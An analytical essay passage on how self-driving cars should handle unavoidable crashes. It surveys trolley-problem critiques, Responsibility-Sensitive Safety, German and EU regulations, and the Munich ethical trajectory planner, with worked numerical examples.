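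The argument depends on egoistic settings harming other people more than they protect the owner, and nobody has measured either effect. It does show that the dial greatly affects people other than the owner, including pedestrians, who have no dial and can't tell how an approaching car's is set. Lawlor agrees with Gogoll and Müller that the choice shouldn't be left to owners or the market, but he rejects the setting they favour. A policy that lowers the average risk may raise the risk for a careful pedestrian, who could die because other people were careless.

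### Is the dilemma the wrong model?

Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids argued in 2016 that trolley cases are a poor guide to programming cars. The outcomes in a trolley case are certain, while a car must act on probabilities, and they called reasoning about risks "categorically different" from reasoning about known facts. Trolley cases also set aside moral and legal responsibility and allow only a few considerations. The people who program a car, by contrast, decide together in advance and may consider anything they think relevant.

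Keeling answers the point about certainty by separating the severity of each outcome from its probability, the two quantities in Goodall's formula. Trolley cases don't provide the probabilities, but they help to settle what the severities should measure, and no planner can calculate expected harm until somebody has settled that. This seems right, although it doesn't help with the harder engineering problem of estimating the probabilities.

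Lawlor answers that risk can be added to a trolley case, and gives an example adapted from Nyholm and Smids. A lorry appears in front of a car carrying five people. If the car stays in its lane, there is a 90% chance of a collision, in which each passenger would have a 40% chance of dying, so the expected deaths are 5 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 1.8. If it swerves, there is a 10% chance of hitting a pedestrian on the pavement, who would then have a 10% chance of dying, so the expected deaths are 0.01. Lawlor suspects that most people would say the car should swerve, but he argues that it should not. He compares the swerve to a surgeon saving five patients by performing a procedure on a healthy man without his consent, at a 1% risk of killing him, which hardly anyone would allow.

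The comparison is doubtful because all driving imposes some risk on pedestrians who haven't agreed to it, whereas hospitals don't put visitors at risk to benefit other patients. Still, Lawlor's case undermines the complaint that the trolley method can't handle probabilities. Nyholm writes in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (2023) that philosophers still disagree about the value of the comparison.

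Himmelreich (2018) argues in *Never Mind the Trolley* that the assumptions of a trolley case conflict, because a car slow enough to make a meaningful choice can usually stop, and a car too fast to stop has too little control to choose. In the earlier example of a pedestrian 10 m ahead, the car could stop from 40 km/h. At 50 km/h it could not stop but could still steer 1.1 m sideways. By the same calculation, it could move 0.64 m at 60 km/h and only 0.25 m at 80 km/h. The car is therefore unable to stop but still able to choose only within a narrow band of speeds. Himmelreich's point holds at most speeds, but not at 50 km/h, an ordinary urban limit.

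He would rather study everyday driving, such as approaching a crossing with a poor view or turning across oncoming traffic. The stakes in any one case are low, but these situations come up all the time. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) continues this line of work and objects that advice on crash dilemmas assumes the crash will happen. One such everyday question is how fast to drive at dusk past a verge where deer are feeding, and the answer will affect far more animals than any rule for the last half second before a crash.

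*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it doubtful that any car will ever have to solve a trolley problem. The World Economic Forum's *Why we have the ethics of self-driving cars all wrong* explains why such cases should be rare: the car must see the collision coming and have only one other path, that path must also be fatal, and there must still be time to take it. By contrast, *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) treats every junction where a collision is imminent as some form of trolley problem, and uses human feedback to train one utilitarian and one Kantian version of a driving component.

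### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known rules for keeping a self-driving car out of dilemmas altogether come from *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), written at the Israeli company Mobileye. Its model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), expresses the legal duty of care mathematically. It has five rules: do not hit anyone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not take the right of way when others fail to give it, be careful where visibility is limited, and prevent an accident if you can do so without causing another.

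The rule about hitting from behind sets a minimum distance to the car in front:

$$d_{\min}=\left[v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a_{\text{acc}}\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\rho a_{\text{acc}})^2}{2a_{\text{own}}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{lead}}}\right]_+$$

Here *v_r* and *v_f* are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and *ρ* is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the front car brakes at *a*<sub>lead</sub> while the rear car accelerates at *a*<sub>acc</sub> until it responds and then brakes only at *a*<sub>own</sub>. The subscript + means that a negative result counts as zero.

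If one car is following another, both at 20 m/s (72 km/h), and the front car brakes at 8 m/s², the rear car is assumed to accelerate at 2 m/s² during its 0.5 s response time and then brake at 4 m/s². The rear car covers 10 + 0.25 = 10.25 m before it responds, reaching 21 m/s, and then 21²/8 ≈ 55.1 m while braking. The front car stops in 20²/16 = 25 m. The minimum distance between them is therefore 10.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40.4 m, or about two seconds' driving.

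The safety proof works by induction. The car starts at a safe distance. Whenever the gap falls to the minimum, the car responds within *ρ* and brakes at *a*<sub>own</sub> or harder, and the formula guarantees that it either regains a safe distance or stops in time. The car is then safe again, and the argument repeats. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed with a theorem prover that following the rule prevents collisions along the lane. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that there would be no accidents if every driver obeyed all the rules and the assumptions held, which they call utopia.

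The safe distance depends heavily on the assumptions. If the car in front can brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops in 20 m and the safe distance becomes 45.4 m, so a car following at 40.4 m is no longer guaranteed to stop in time. If braking were assumed to be unlimited, a car would have to treat every car ahead as stationary, which here requires a distance of 65.4 m and would make normal traffic impossible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the assumed values. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) interprets RSS as obliging cars to avoid aggressive driving while permitting them to drive assertively, and it treats the line between the two as dependent on what a society accepts.

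RSS would also remove much of the reason for driving over a dog instead of braking, because a following car that keeps its RSS distance can stop too.

But RSS guarantees only that the car will not cause a crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a car with traffic on every side cannot stop other vehicles from hitting it. When somebody else creates the danger, RSS requires the car to take evasive action only if it can still respond properly to everyone else. If no such manoeuvre exists, RSS has no rule for whom the car should hit.

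### A car without a rule still does something

In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), Gerdes accepts that companies aren't programming trolley problems. But he argues that a car running RSS would still do something in an unavoidable collision, whether or not anyone had designed that behaviour, and that it is fair to ask what. This is a strong reply to the view that a car won't face dilemmas if its specification omits them.

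Keeling argues that trolley cases are useful even if no self-driving car ever encounters one. Similarly, the ideal gas law describes real gases well enough to be useful, although no real gas is ideal. In the case of the skidding motorcyclist, if the car is morally permitted to brake, then avoiding harm cannot be the only thing that matters, however rare such cases are.

Himmelreich objected that trolley cases suit software with written rules, whereas much driving software learns its behaviour and has no obvious place for them. Keeling concedes that this objection defeats algorithms that take a dilemma as input and return a verdict, including Leben's. He thinks designers should use trolley cases to work out what matters, then build the car by other means. Himmelreich also argued that the car's values need broad public acceptance, which makes the problem one of social choice. Keeling agrees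 that acceptance is necessary but denies that it is enough, since a majority could accept an immoral rule.

### Traffic law, with exceptions

Gerdes, working with engineers at Ford, argues in the paper by D'Amato and colleagues that driving already has a social contract, which is traffic law as the courts interpret it. The car keeps its duty of care to everyone and obeys the traffic code. It may break the code only if a collision is imminent, no lawful manoeuvre would avoid it, obeying would do more harm, and the manoeuvre breaches no duty to anyone else. These conditions resemble the necessity defence in American law, which can excuse a driver who breaks a rule to prevent a greater harm. A Texas court has likewise held that leaving a lane to avoid a fallen branch or a stray cyclist is not an offence when it is prudent to do so.

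To make this work in a planner, D'Amato and colleagues surround the car with a duty-of-care envelope, the minimum distance it must keep from others. Anyone or anything that breaches the envelope becomes the "imminent hazard", and the car may not bring anyone else inside the envelope while responding to it. If a pedestrian steps out and the oncoming lane is empty, the car crosses the double yellow line to go round her. If a vehicle is approaching in that lane, the car stays in its own lane and brakes as hard as it can.

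In the earlier example with a pedestrian ahead and an oncoming cyclist, this car therefore brakes and hits the pedestrian at 32 km/h. It would do so even if swerving had only a 5% chance of hitting the cyclist, although the invented severities would then give an expected harm of 0.5 for swerving and 4 for braking. Gerdes defends such results by asking why the car should harm someone who was obeying the law and had no part in the conflict.

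D'Amato and colleagues warn that if the envelope is too large, a car may have to hit a pedestrian because avoiding her would take it too close to another vehicle, even if the vehicles would not touch. They note that RSS distances are considerably greater than the law requires. Their principles also don't settle every dilemma. If two people run out from opposite kerbs, both have breached the envelope, and the car has no rule for choosing which of them to hit.

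D'Amato and colleagues leave unclear whether a car may break the traffic code to avoid hitting an animal. They list animals, along with falling objects, among the natural hazards that can breach the envelope. But they say the threat of human harm justifies breaking the code, then in the same sentence define harm as a collision of any severity. A car programmed to cross a line into an empty lane only to prevent human harm would hit a dog in its path, whereas one programmed to do so to prevent any collision would go round it.

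### Braking in lane as the default

In most of these dilemmas, Lawlor and Gerdes both have the car brake hard and stay in its lane. Some would make that the whole rule, because it is predictable and requires no ranking of people. Braking is also certain to do some good. In the example at 50 km/h, it removes about 60% of the car's energy before impact, whereas steering hard removes almost none.

Applied literally, though, the rule fails D'Amato and colleagues' simplest case, because the car would hit a pedestrian rather than swerve into an empty lane. Lawlor allows a swerve when it puts nobody else at risk, or only at negligible risk, but he says only that "negligible" is far below a 1% chance of death. He is right that 1% is high by road standards. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the probability of a fatal accident at one in a million per hour of human driving, so 1% is the risk from 10,000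 hours. But the car has to be programmed with a specific limit. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that its sensors have missed a cyclist in the empty lane, and a collision would kill the cyclist half the time. Swerving then carries a one in 2,000 risk of killing a cyclist, equal to the risk from 500 hours of driving. A limit stricter than that would forbid the swerve, and the car would hit the pedestrian.

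The default also leads to more deaths whenever the larger group is in the lane. In Lawlor's crossing case, the car hits five people instead of one. He replies that people will take more care if their safety depends on their own behaviour, which might save lives overall, but he doesn't rest his case on this possibility. Braking can also be dangerous, as in Nusca's example, where a lorry is close behind. Lawlor answers that the driver behind has a duty to leave enough room, which settles who is to blame but doesn't prevent the crash.

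How the car responds to an animal that nobody listed depends on what triggers the brakes. If the planner brakes only for classes of object with an assigned severity, it still treats a dog with a weight of zero as empty road. If it brakes for anything solid in the lane, it will stop for the dog without having to identify it, but it will also stop for some harmless debris.

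## What laws and approval rules require

When an authority approves a self-driving car for public roads, it also approves, knowingly or not, what the car will do when it cannot avoid a crash. A few lawmakers have therefore written rules for unavoidable crashes. Most of these rules forbid certain ways of choosing a victim and leave the rest to the manufacturer.

### The German Ethics Commission

In 2016 the German transport minister appointed an ethics commission under Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. Its members included philosophers, lawyers, a Catholic bishop, the president of the national automobile club and senior managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) produced 20 rules. Under the fifth, cars should avoid getting into dilemmas, through better sensors and brakes, signals to people at risk and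 defensive driving.

When a dangerous situation arises anyway, Rule 7 gives human life top priority and requires the software to accept damage to animals or property if this prevents personal injury. The rule applies only when protecting an animal conflicts with protecting a person, so a car with an empty road behind it may still brake for a dog. But the rule sets no minimum risk of injury. In the earlier example, a hard stop carried a risk to people equivalent to 0.002 of a death. Under a literal reading of Rule 7, the car would drive on, however much weight the dog's life was given. Almost every hard stop carries some risk of this kind, so this reading gives animals a weight close to zero. The Commission probably had larger conflicts in mind, such as swerving into a tree to spare a deer.

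Rule 9, on choices between people, prohibits any distinction by personal features, such as age, gender and physical or mental constitution, and prohibits setting victims off against one another. It allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". It also forbids people who help to create the risks of traffic from sacrificing anyone who does not, which protects the bystander on the pavement much as Hübner and White's constraint does. The ban on setting off victims is hard to reconcile with the allowance for reducing injuries, because a car that swerves away from five people and into one has reduced the number of injuries but has also, on the face of it, set one victim off against five.

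The Commission went back and forth on whether the number of lives should count. It cited a Constitutional Court ruling on hijacked aircraft, which held that sacrificing innocent people to save others degrades them to mere instruments. It then reasoned that nobody knows in advance whom a car's programming will harm, so a program that lowers everyone's risk by the same amount is in the interest of even the people it later kills. Next it rejected offsetting one life against another, even in an emergency. Its experts were openly divided, but it finally conceded that minimising the number of victims might be permissible when several lives are already in immediate danger.

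The transport ministry's summary left out this hesitation. According to Insurance Journal (2017), the ministry said the software should choose whichever action would hurt people least, even if that meant destroying property or hitting animals. This applies the harm-minimisation rule only to people, and it is much simpler than anything the Commission had agreed on.

### Punishing a driver and programming a car

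German lawyers were discussing such cases half a century before Foot. In 1915 Josef Kohler imagined a driver who can no longer stop and must kill either someone straight ahead or someone to the left or right. In 1951 Hans Welzel described a runaway freight wagon rolling down a mountain line towards a stationary passenger train. A railway official switches it onto the only siding, where it kills three workers, as he expected. Both lawyers asked whether a court should punish the man who made the choice. Kohler answered "certainly not", and Welzel also thought the official was not culpable.

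The Commission treated Welzel's case as the legal version of the trolley problem. Lando Kirchmair, a legal scholar who co-wrote a book on these dilemmas, objects that this confuses two tasks. A criminal court judges what one person did, whereas a legislator decides in advance for every car. German law can treat a killing as unlawful and still excuse the person who did it. Such an excuse makes much more sense for an official with seconds to act than for a programmer with months. Welzel's verdict therefore doesn't show that a car *should* divert.

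Under Rule 8, a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but not necessarily culpably, and programmers cannot readily turn that judgement into code. The Commission concluded that genuine dilemmas cannot be standardised, and it suggested a public agency to learn from accidents as they happen. This position is reasonable for an ethics commission, but it does not give engineers a rule they can program into a car's planning software.

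### Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act

Germany turned part of the report into law in 2021. The wording comes from the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), the federal government's bill, which took effect almost unchanged that July. Section 1e(2) requires a self-driving car to have an accident-avoidance system that

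- aims to avoid and reduce damage;
- considers the importance of the legal interests at stake when it must damage one or another, with human life as the highest priority;
- applies no further weighting by personal characteristics when it must endanger one human life or another.

The second clause puts human life first but doesn't rank the other interests. Rule 7 put preventing personal injury ahead of protecting animals and property. The Act only requires designers to consider how important each interest is, so a car that braked for a dog at a slight risk of whiplash could arguably comply. The third clause covers only danger to life. If two people each faced a broken leg, its wording alone wouldn't prohibit the car from choosing between them by age.

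Kirchmair mainly objects that the Act has no rule on how the number of people at risk should affect the car's choice. It omits Rule 9's ban on setting victims off against one another, but it doesn't require the car to protect the larger group either. If five people are on one path and one is on the other, the car may apparently take either path, and the manufacturer decides which. A 2022 decree, issued in response to the Mercedes-Benz remarks about saving occupants, forbids giving people outside the car lower priority than those inside, but it has no rule on numbers either. Kirchmair and his co-author, Norbert Paulo, want regulation to be precise enough for software to follow, or to "talk to code", in a phrase Hölzer quotes.

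Kirchmair leans towards protecting the larger group. He argues that a car compares probabilities of harm and doesn't select someone for certain death, and that road users share the danger without knowing which group they will be in. The second point is the self-interest argument, limited to road users. Most German legal scholars disagree with him because they read the constitution's guarantee of human dignity as a ban on weighing lives. His complaint about the gap doesn't depend on whether cars should protect the larger group. Either way, a private company now makes that decision without having to tell anyone.

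The bill is much more exact about everyday obstructions. If the car could continue only by breaking traffic law, it must stop in a safe state and may propose a manoeuvre to its technical supervisor, a person who can approve it remotely. It would stop behind an obstacle as Gerdes and Thornton's car with hard constraints did, but the supervisor could let it continue. The car must also refuse any order from the supervisor that would endanger people, though this rule would not make it refuse an order to drive over an injured dog.

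### When a European car must avoid a crash

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022) sets the conditions for approving fully automated vehicles on fixed routes, in defined areas and in car parks. In an emergency, the automated driving system must avoid reasonably foreseeable collisions and minimise risks to the safety of its occupants and other road users. This resembles the harm-minimisation rule, but the regulation doesn't specify whether the car should add up risks across people, so it doesn't resolve a choice between hitting five people and hitting one.

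When some risk to human life is unavoidable, point 2.1.1.1 of the regulation forbids any weighting based on personal characteristics. Point 2.1.1.2 forbids putting the lives of people inside the vehicle ahead of the lives of people outside it. The regulation has no matching rule to protect occupants, so it might allow a car that always put them last.

The regulation is far more exact about when a car must avoid a crash than about how it should choose between crashes. When a vehicle or a pedestrian moves into the car's path, the car must avoid a collision if the time left before impact exceeds a threshold. The published thresholds fit the formula

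$$T=\frac{v}{2\beta}+\rho+\frac{\tau}{2}$$

Here *v* is the closing speed, *β* the assumed deceleration (6 m/s² for an ordinary car with belted passengers), *ρ* the delay before braking starts (0.1 s) and *τ* the time the brakes take to reach full force (0.3 s). At 50 km/h the threshold is 13.9/12 + 0.1 + 0.15 ≈ 1.41 s. In the earlier example, the pedestrian steps out 10 m ahead of a car at that speed, which leaves 0.72 s, so the rule doesn't require the car to avoid the collision.

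If parked cars hid the pedestrian, the regulation requires the car to cut its speed by at least 20 km/h before impact. The car in the example brakes from 50 km/h to 32 km/h, which is 2 km/h too little. If it had been travelling at 48 km/h, it would have hit the pedestrian at 28 km/h and just met the requirement. In this case, the regulation affects how fast the car passes the parked cars more than what it does in the last second.

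At speeds of up to 60 km/h, the car must avoid hitting a pedestrian in plain view who is crossing at no more than 5 km/h. This is walking pace, and a running child is faster. Beyond this limit, a manufacturer may have the car reduce the severity of a crash it can no longer avoid, but only if the manufacturer can demonstrate that this makes occupants and other road users safer. The regulation gives the example of prioritising braking over another manoeuvre.

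### Vulnerability without personal characteristics

Point 2.1.2 adds that the car's strategy should take the vulnerability of road users into account. This fits well with the ban on personal characteristics when the choice is between a cyclist and someone inside a car, because the difference in risk comes mainly from the vehicle. The two rules are harder to reconcile when a crash would hurt one pedestrian more than another. With the earlier risks of death, 0.05 for a 20-year-old and 0.15 for a 70-year-old, a planner that assesses each person's vulnerability steers at the 20-year-old because of age.

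A manufacturer could defend this planner by reading "weighting" narrowly. Let the planner minimise

$$\sum_i w_i\,r_i$$

where *rᵢ* is person *i*'s risk of dying and *wᵢ* is the value placed on that person's life. On the narrow reading, the ban applies only to *w*. The planner may use age to estimate *r* as long as every life has the same *w*. On a broad reading, age may not affect *r* either. The planner then gives both pedestrians the average risk of 0.10 and has no reason to prefer hitting one of them. If it chooses at random, 100 such cases lead to 10 expected deaths, against five on the narrow reading.

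The broad reading of the ban is probably right. A ban that let a car aim at young people because they are more likely to survive would surprise most of the people it is meant to protect. The wording also supports the broad reading, since the ban uses "shall" while the sentence on vulnerability uses only "should". Under this reading, a car can still comply with both if vulnerability refers to the type of road user, such as pedestrian or cyclist, rather than the individual.

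It is less clear whether a helmet counts as a personal characteristic. It changes a motorcyclist's risk, but it is something a person wears. The regulation doesn't define personal characteristics, and the German Commission's examples don't include clothing or equipment. If a helmet isn't a personal characteristic, point 2.1.2 seems to favour taking it into account, which would lead the car to hit the helmeted rider.

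Unequal treatment can also begin at detection, before the planner compares any options. Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, points out that children are harder for sensors to detect because they are smaller, and that training data may include too few people from some groups. If a car at 50 km/h detects a child 0.2 s later than it would an adult, it travels another 2.8 m before it starts to brake, even if its cost function treats the two alike. To correct this, engineers may have to label people in the training data by group and give the rare cases more weight. A ban on using personal characteristics anywhere in the system would prevent that correction. Hölzer adds that current systems can't reliably detect age or gender and sometimes miscount people, so for now the ban mostly forbids something cars can't do.

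### Animals, and people under the car

The regulation requires the car to respond to relevant objects. Its non-exhaustive list of these includes road users, debris and lost cargo, but not animals. Animals do appear in an annex on test scenarios, which gives examples of them standing in the lane, moving into it or waiting on the shoulder. A companion table matches events to responses, such as yielding or stopping, and has rows for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists but none for animals or debris. An approval authority can therefore expect a manufacturer to have considered a dog in the lane, but the examples don't indicate what the car should do.

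The duty to minimise risk covers occupants and other road users, which presumably excludes dogs. A dog's best protection may be to count as an obstacle, because the car must detect the risk of colliding with an obstacle that appears suddenly, and must brake or steer to avoid foreseeable collisions. On that reading, a dog gets the same protection as an inanimate object in the road.

An amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), revised some definitions and added requirements for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h, but it didn't change the rules on emergencies or the list of objects. A parking car must avoid every collision with road users or obstacles in its path, but the tests use the "smallest relevant object", which the amendment defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can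 detect and react to. A cat may well be smaller than that. Animals come up once, in a rule that systems that don't allow occupants may operate only when no person or animal is inside the vehicle, which doesn't protect animals outside it.

Point 2.1.5 of the original regulation requires the ADS, after a crash, to aim to stop the car and to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre. The car may resume normal driving only once its own checks or an operator confirm that it is in a safe operational state. The point doesn't mention a person trapped under the car, who could be dragged if the manoeuvre takes the car to the roadside, as happened with a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco in 2023.

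### UN, British and American rules

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which a person must be ready to take over. It comes closer than the German Act to specifying how a car must act. According to Hölzer, braking is the default, and the car may swerve to avoid a crash only if this is at least as safe as braking for everyone concerned, causes no collision with another vehicle or road user in its predicted path, and doesn't force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably hard. The second condition doesn't state how likely a collision must be, so it is unclear whether a 5% chance of hitting a cyclist would rule out a swerve. A dog in the next lane would presumably not rule one out, because it is neither a vehicle nor a road user.

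Hölzer thinks the German Act leads to much the same result, because swerving can't be justified as reducing harm unless the car can foresee where the swerve will end. Other people may react unpredictably, and a car that leaves the road may roll over or lose grip on the verge. This is a good argument for current systems, but the Act's wording doesn't require braking, and a manufacturer with more confidence in its estimates could read it differently. UN bodies have also been drafting a broader regulation for automated driving systems, and the 2026 European amendment cites the evolving UN framework as one reason for its new definitions.

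In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to issue safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government planned to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027. The Act has no clause on crash dilemmas, and its standard doesn't help much with them, because even a careful and competent driver acts on reflex in the last half second before a crash.

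In 2016 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration asked manufacturers to address "ethical considerations", but it dropped the subject from its guidance the following year. As of 2023, neither federal nor state law regulated how cars should act in crash dilemmas. Arizona's 2021 law is typical in requiring a car to reach a minimal risk condition when its driving system fails. This requirement covers where the car stops but doesn't regulate whom it hits.

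### The numbers left to manufacturers

A planner needs severities and an acceptable level of risk, and the European regulation prescribes neither. A footnote suggests one death per 10 million hours of operation (10⁻⁷ per hour) as a possible criterion for bringing a system to market. This is a tenth of the rate that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave for human driving. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), the guide from the European Commission's research centre, stresses that the figure is only an example and that manufacturers define their own criteria and choose how to measure them. It gives no guidance on the regulation's section about emergencies.

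A manufacturer that adopted the footnote's figure would struggle to show that its cars met it. The 200 million miles that Waymo reports would take 10 million hours at an assumed average of 20 mph. Over that distance, a fleet that exactly met the figure would have one death on average, but a fleet twice as dangerous would still have no more than one about 40% of the time. The regulation also calls for evidence on each safety-relevant type of situation, for which there would be even less data.

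A total also doesn't show who dies. Hölzer warns that a system could reduce total crashes while shifting danger from people in cars to pedestrians. The ban on subordinating outsiders would cover a planner designed to do this, but perhaps not one that did it because its sensors were poor at detecting pedestrians.

Two planners can obey every prohibition and still put different people at risk. In the earlier example, the invented severities were 4 for the pedestrian ahead and 10 for the oncoming cyclist. If swerving has a 45% chance of hitting the cyclist, its expected harm is 4.5 and the car brakes. Another manufacturer might set the cyclist's severity at 8, perhaps from different crash data. The expected harm of swerving is then 3.6, and the car turns towards the cyclist. Neither planner uses a personal characteristic or favours its own occupants, and the regulation's emergency rules give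 an approval authority little basis for deciding which severity is right.

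## Crash-choice algorithms tested in simulation

Regulators leave severities and weights to manufacturers, so anyone who builds a planner to choose between crashes has to supply them. Researchers have done this mostly in simulation. One of the most complete designs comes from the Technical University of Munich. In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) combined several of the rival principles in one planner and put the code online. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a version the following year.

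### How the Munich planner works

At each time step, the planner generates a set of candidate trajectories from the car's current position and speed. For each trajectory, it estimates the risk to every road user, which Geisslinger and colleagues define as expected harm. It then sorts the trajectories into four levels of validity, gives a penalty score to each one in the highest non-empty level, and picks the one with the lowest score. The car follows that trajectory for one time step, and then the planner starts again.

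The planner calculates the probability of a collision using a neural network that predicts where each road user will go. The network predicts a most likely path with a bell-shaped spread of possible positions around it, and the probability rises as that spread overlaps more with the space the car will occupy. The planner allows only for errors in these predictions. It assumes that the car has detected everyone, has located them correctly and will follow its own path exactly.

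Harm runs from 0 to 1 and depends mainly on how sharply a collision changes a person's speed. When *A* and *B* collide, the change for *A* is

$$\Delta v_A=\frac{u}{1+m_A/m_B}$$

Here *m* is mass and *u* is the speed of one relative to the other just before impact, which depends on both speeds and on the angle of the collision. In the earlier example, the car hit the pedestrian at 8.8 m/s. If the car weighs 1,500 kg and the pedestrian weighs 75 kg and is standing still, her speed changes by 8.4 m/s and the car's by only 0.4 m/s. The planner converts this change into harm with the formula

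$$H=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,c_0-c_1\Delta v-c_{\text{area}}}}$$

Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the coefficients to American crash records, separately for people in vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. *c*<sub>area</sub> depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact. *H* is the estimated probability of a serious injury, defined as at least 3 on the six-point scale that injury researchers use. Geisslinger and colleagues did not want to decide whether death is worse than a lifelong disability, but using this measure has a similar effect to deciding, because it counts every injury rated 3 or higher as the same harm, whether or not the person dies.

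The harm model ignores age and gender, in line with the German and European rules. It also ignores property damage and harm to animals. If the car hits a 25 kg dog at 50 km/h, the car's speed changes by about 0.2 m/s, so the formula predicts almost no harm to the passengers and does not count the dog's death.

For each person, the planner multiplies the probability of a collision by the harm it would cause at every moment along a trajectory, and takes the highest result as the risk to that person. It doesn't add the results up because a collision now and a collision a tenth of a second later are largely the same event.

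The planner then applies a cap, the maximum acceptable risk. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed it and staying behind would not, the car stays behind. While trajectories within the cap are available, the planner weighs risk against comfort and progress. If none is available, it drops to a lower validity level and considers risk alone. In an unavoidable collision, the planner may have to exceed the cap and fall back on weights, as with the hard constraints that Gerdes and Thornton described. Geisslinger and colleagues propose no value for the cap and think society should agree on one.

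### Four principles in one cost

The cost of risk is a weighted sum:

$$J_{\text{risk}}=w_BJ_B+w_EJ_E+w_MJ_M-w_BJ_R$$

- *J_B*, named after Bayes, is the average risk across all detected road users. Minimising it is the harm-minimisation rule.
- *J_E* is the average difference in risk between each pair of road users, so it rewards equality.
- *J_M* is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, regardless of how likely it is. The planner raises it to a power of at least 1, which shrinks it, because most such collisions are improbable.
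- *J_R* reduces the weight of risk to people who helped to create the danger.

The planner assigns responsibility by calculating the area that each road user could both physically and legally reach. If a pedestrian crosses against a red light and the car would hit him outside that area, the planner discounts his risk by a fraction *r*. It also applies a small discount to motor vehicles because their mass makes them dangerous to others. Geisslinger and colleagues keep *r* below 1 so that everyone's risk still counts. They acknowledge that the software could not distinguish a careless pedestrian from one fleeing danger.

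This term has a problem as written in the preprint, because *J_B* is an average but *J_R* is a plain sum. With four road users and *r* = 0.5 for the pedestrian, *J_B* adds a quarter of his risk to the cost and *J_R* subtracts half of it. The cost would then fall as his risk rose, so the planner would prefer trajectories that endangered him. Geisslinger and colleagues write that using the same weight for both terms prevents this, so the error may be only in the notation. Their simulations did not use *J_R*.

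### Three paths

The principles can disagree even in a very simple case. Suppose that a car has three paths left, with the following expected harm for its passenger, a pedestrian and a cyclist (the figures are invented):

| Path | Passenger | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Total | Highest | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
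| C | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.99 | 0.33 | 0 |

A planner that minimises total harm picks A, where the pedestrian bears all the harm. One that protects whoever would be worst off picks B, which halves the pedestrian's expected harm and raises the total by only 10%. One that aims for equality picks C, where everyone bears the same amount, although the total is nearly twice that of A.

When the principles are combined with equal weights, the planner chooses C rather than B, the compromise. Adding the average, the average difference and the highest value gives 1.00 for A, 0.68 for B and 0.66 for C, and the lowest total wins. Yet C is worse than B for the passenger, the pedestrian and the cyclist. The equality term improves C's score because the cyclist's risk is raised to match the others', even though this helps nobody. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. Reducing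 the weight on equality from 1 to 0.8 is enough to make the planner choose B, but it chooses A only if the weight on average harm is more than 20 times each of the others.

This calculation uses the highest *expected* harm, but the Munich planner's term uses the highest harm regardless of its probability. Suppose the collisions on A and B are certain, while each figure for C represents a 0.33 chance of the worst possible injury. The highest harm on C is then 1, which raises its cost to 1.33, so the planner chooses B. Two sets of crashes with the same expected harm can therefore lead to different choices.

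Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, report a related criticism from a 2023 comment by Kirchmair and Paulo, who argued that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that these principles may directly conflict in certain scenarios. The three paths support this criticism.

### Who gained and who lost

Geisslinger and colleagues ran their planner with equal weights through 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, an open collection of traffic scenes for testing planners. Some scenes reproduce recorded traffic, while researchers designed others to be dangerous. They cover cities, country roads and motorways in the United States, Europe and China. For comparison, the team also ran a selfish planner, which minimises only the risk to its own car, and a standard planner, which does not consider risk.

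Most of the risks were close to zero under every planner, so the comparison uses the 100 highest values for each group of road users. The selfish and ethical planners both reduced risk for everybody compared with the standard one. People in the car faced similar risks under the selfish and ethical planners, but people outside it, especially pedestrians and cyclists, faced much lower risks under the ethical one. Geisslinger and colleagues describe this as a shift of risk from pedestrians and cyclists to the car, with the risk to pedestrians and cyclists falling more than the risk to the car rises. They give no percentages for either change. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk than people in vehicles, because a collision hurts them more.

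In Geisslinger and colleagues' simulated crashes, people outside the car suffered about as much total harm under the ethical planner as under the selfish one. The researchers attributed this to unavoidable inaccuracy in the risk estimates and to the small number of crashes. Both explanations are plausible, but the evidence that the planner lowers its own estimate of risk is still stronger than the evidence that it prevents injuries.

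### The car's risk and everyone's risk

Tolksdorf and colleagues object that the Munich planner estimates risk only from the car's side. They are right about uncertainty, because a driver with the self-driving car in his blind spot may not know what it will do, even if its sensors are tracking him perfectly. They also claim that the planner ignores differences in severity. This seems unfair, since its formula calculates a far larger change of speed for a pedestrian than for the car that hits her.

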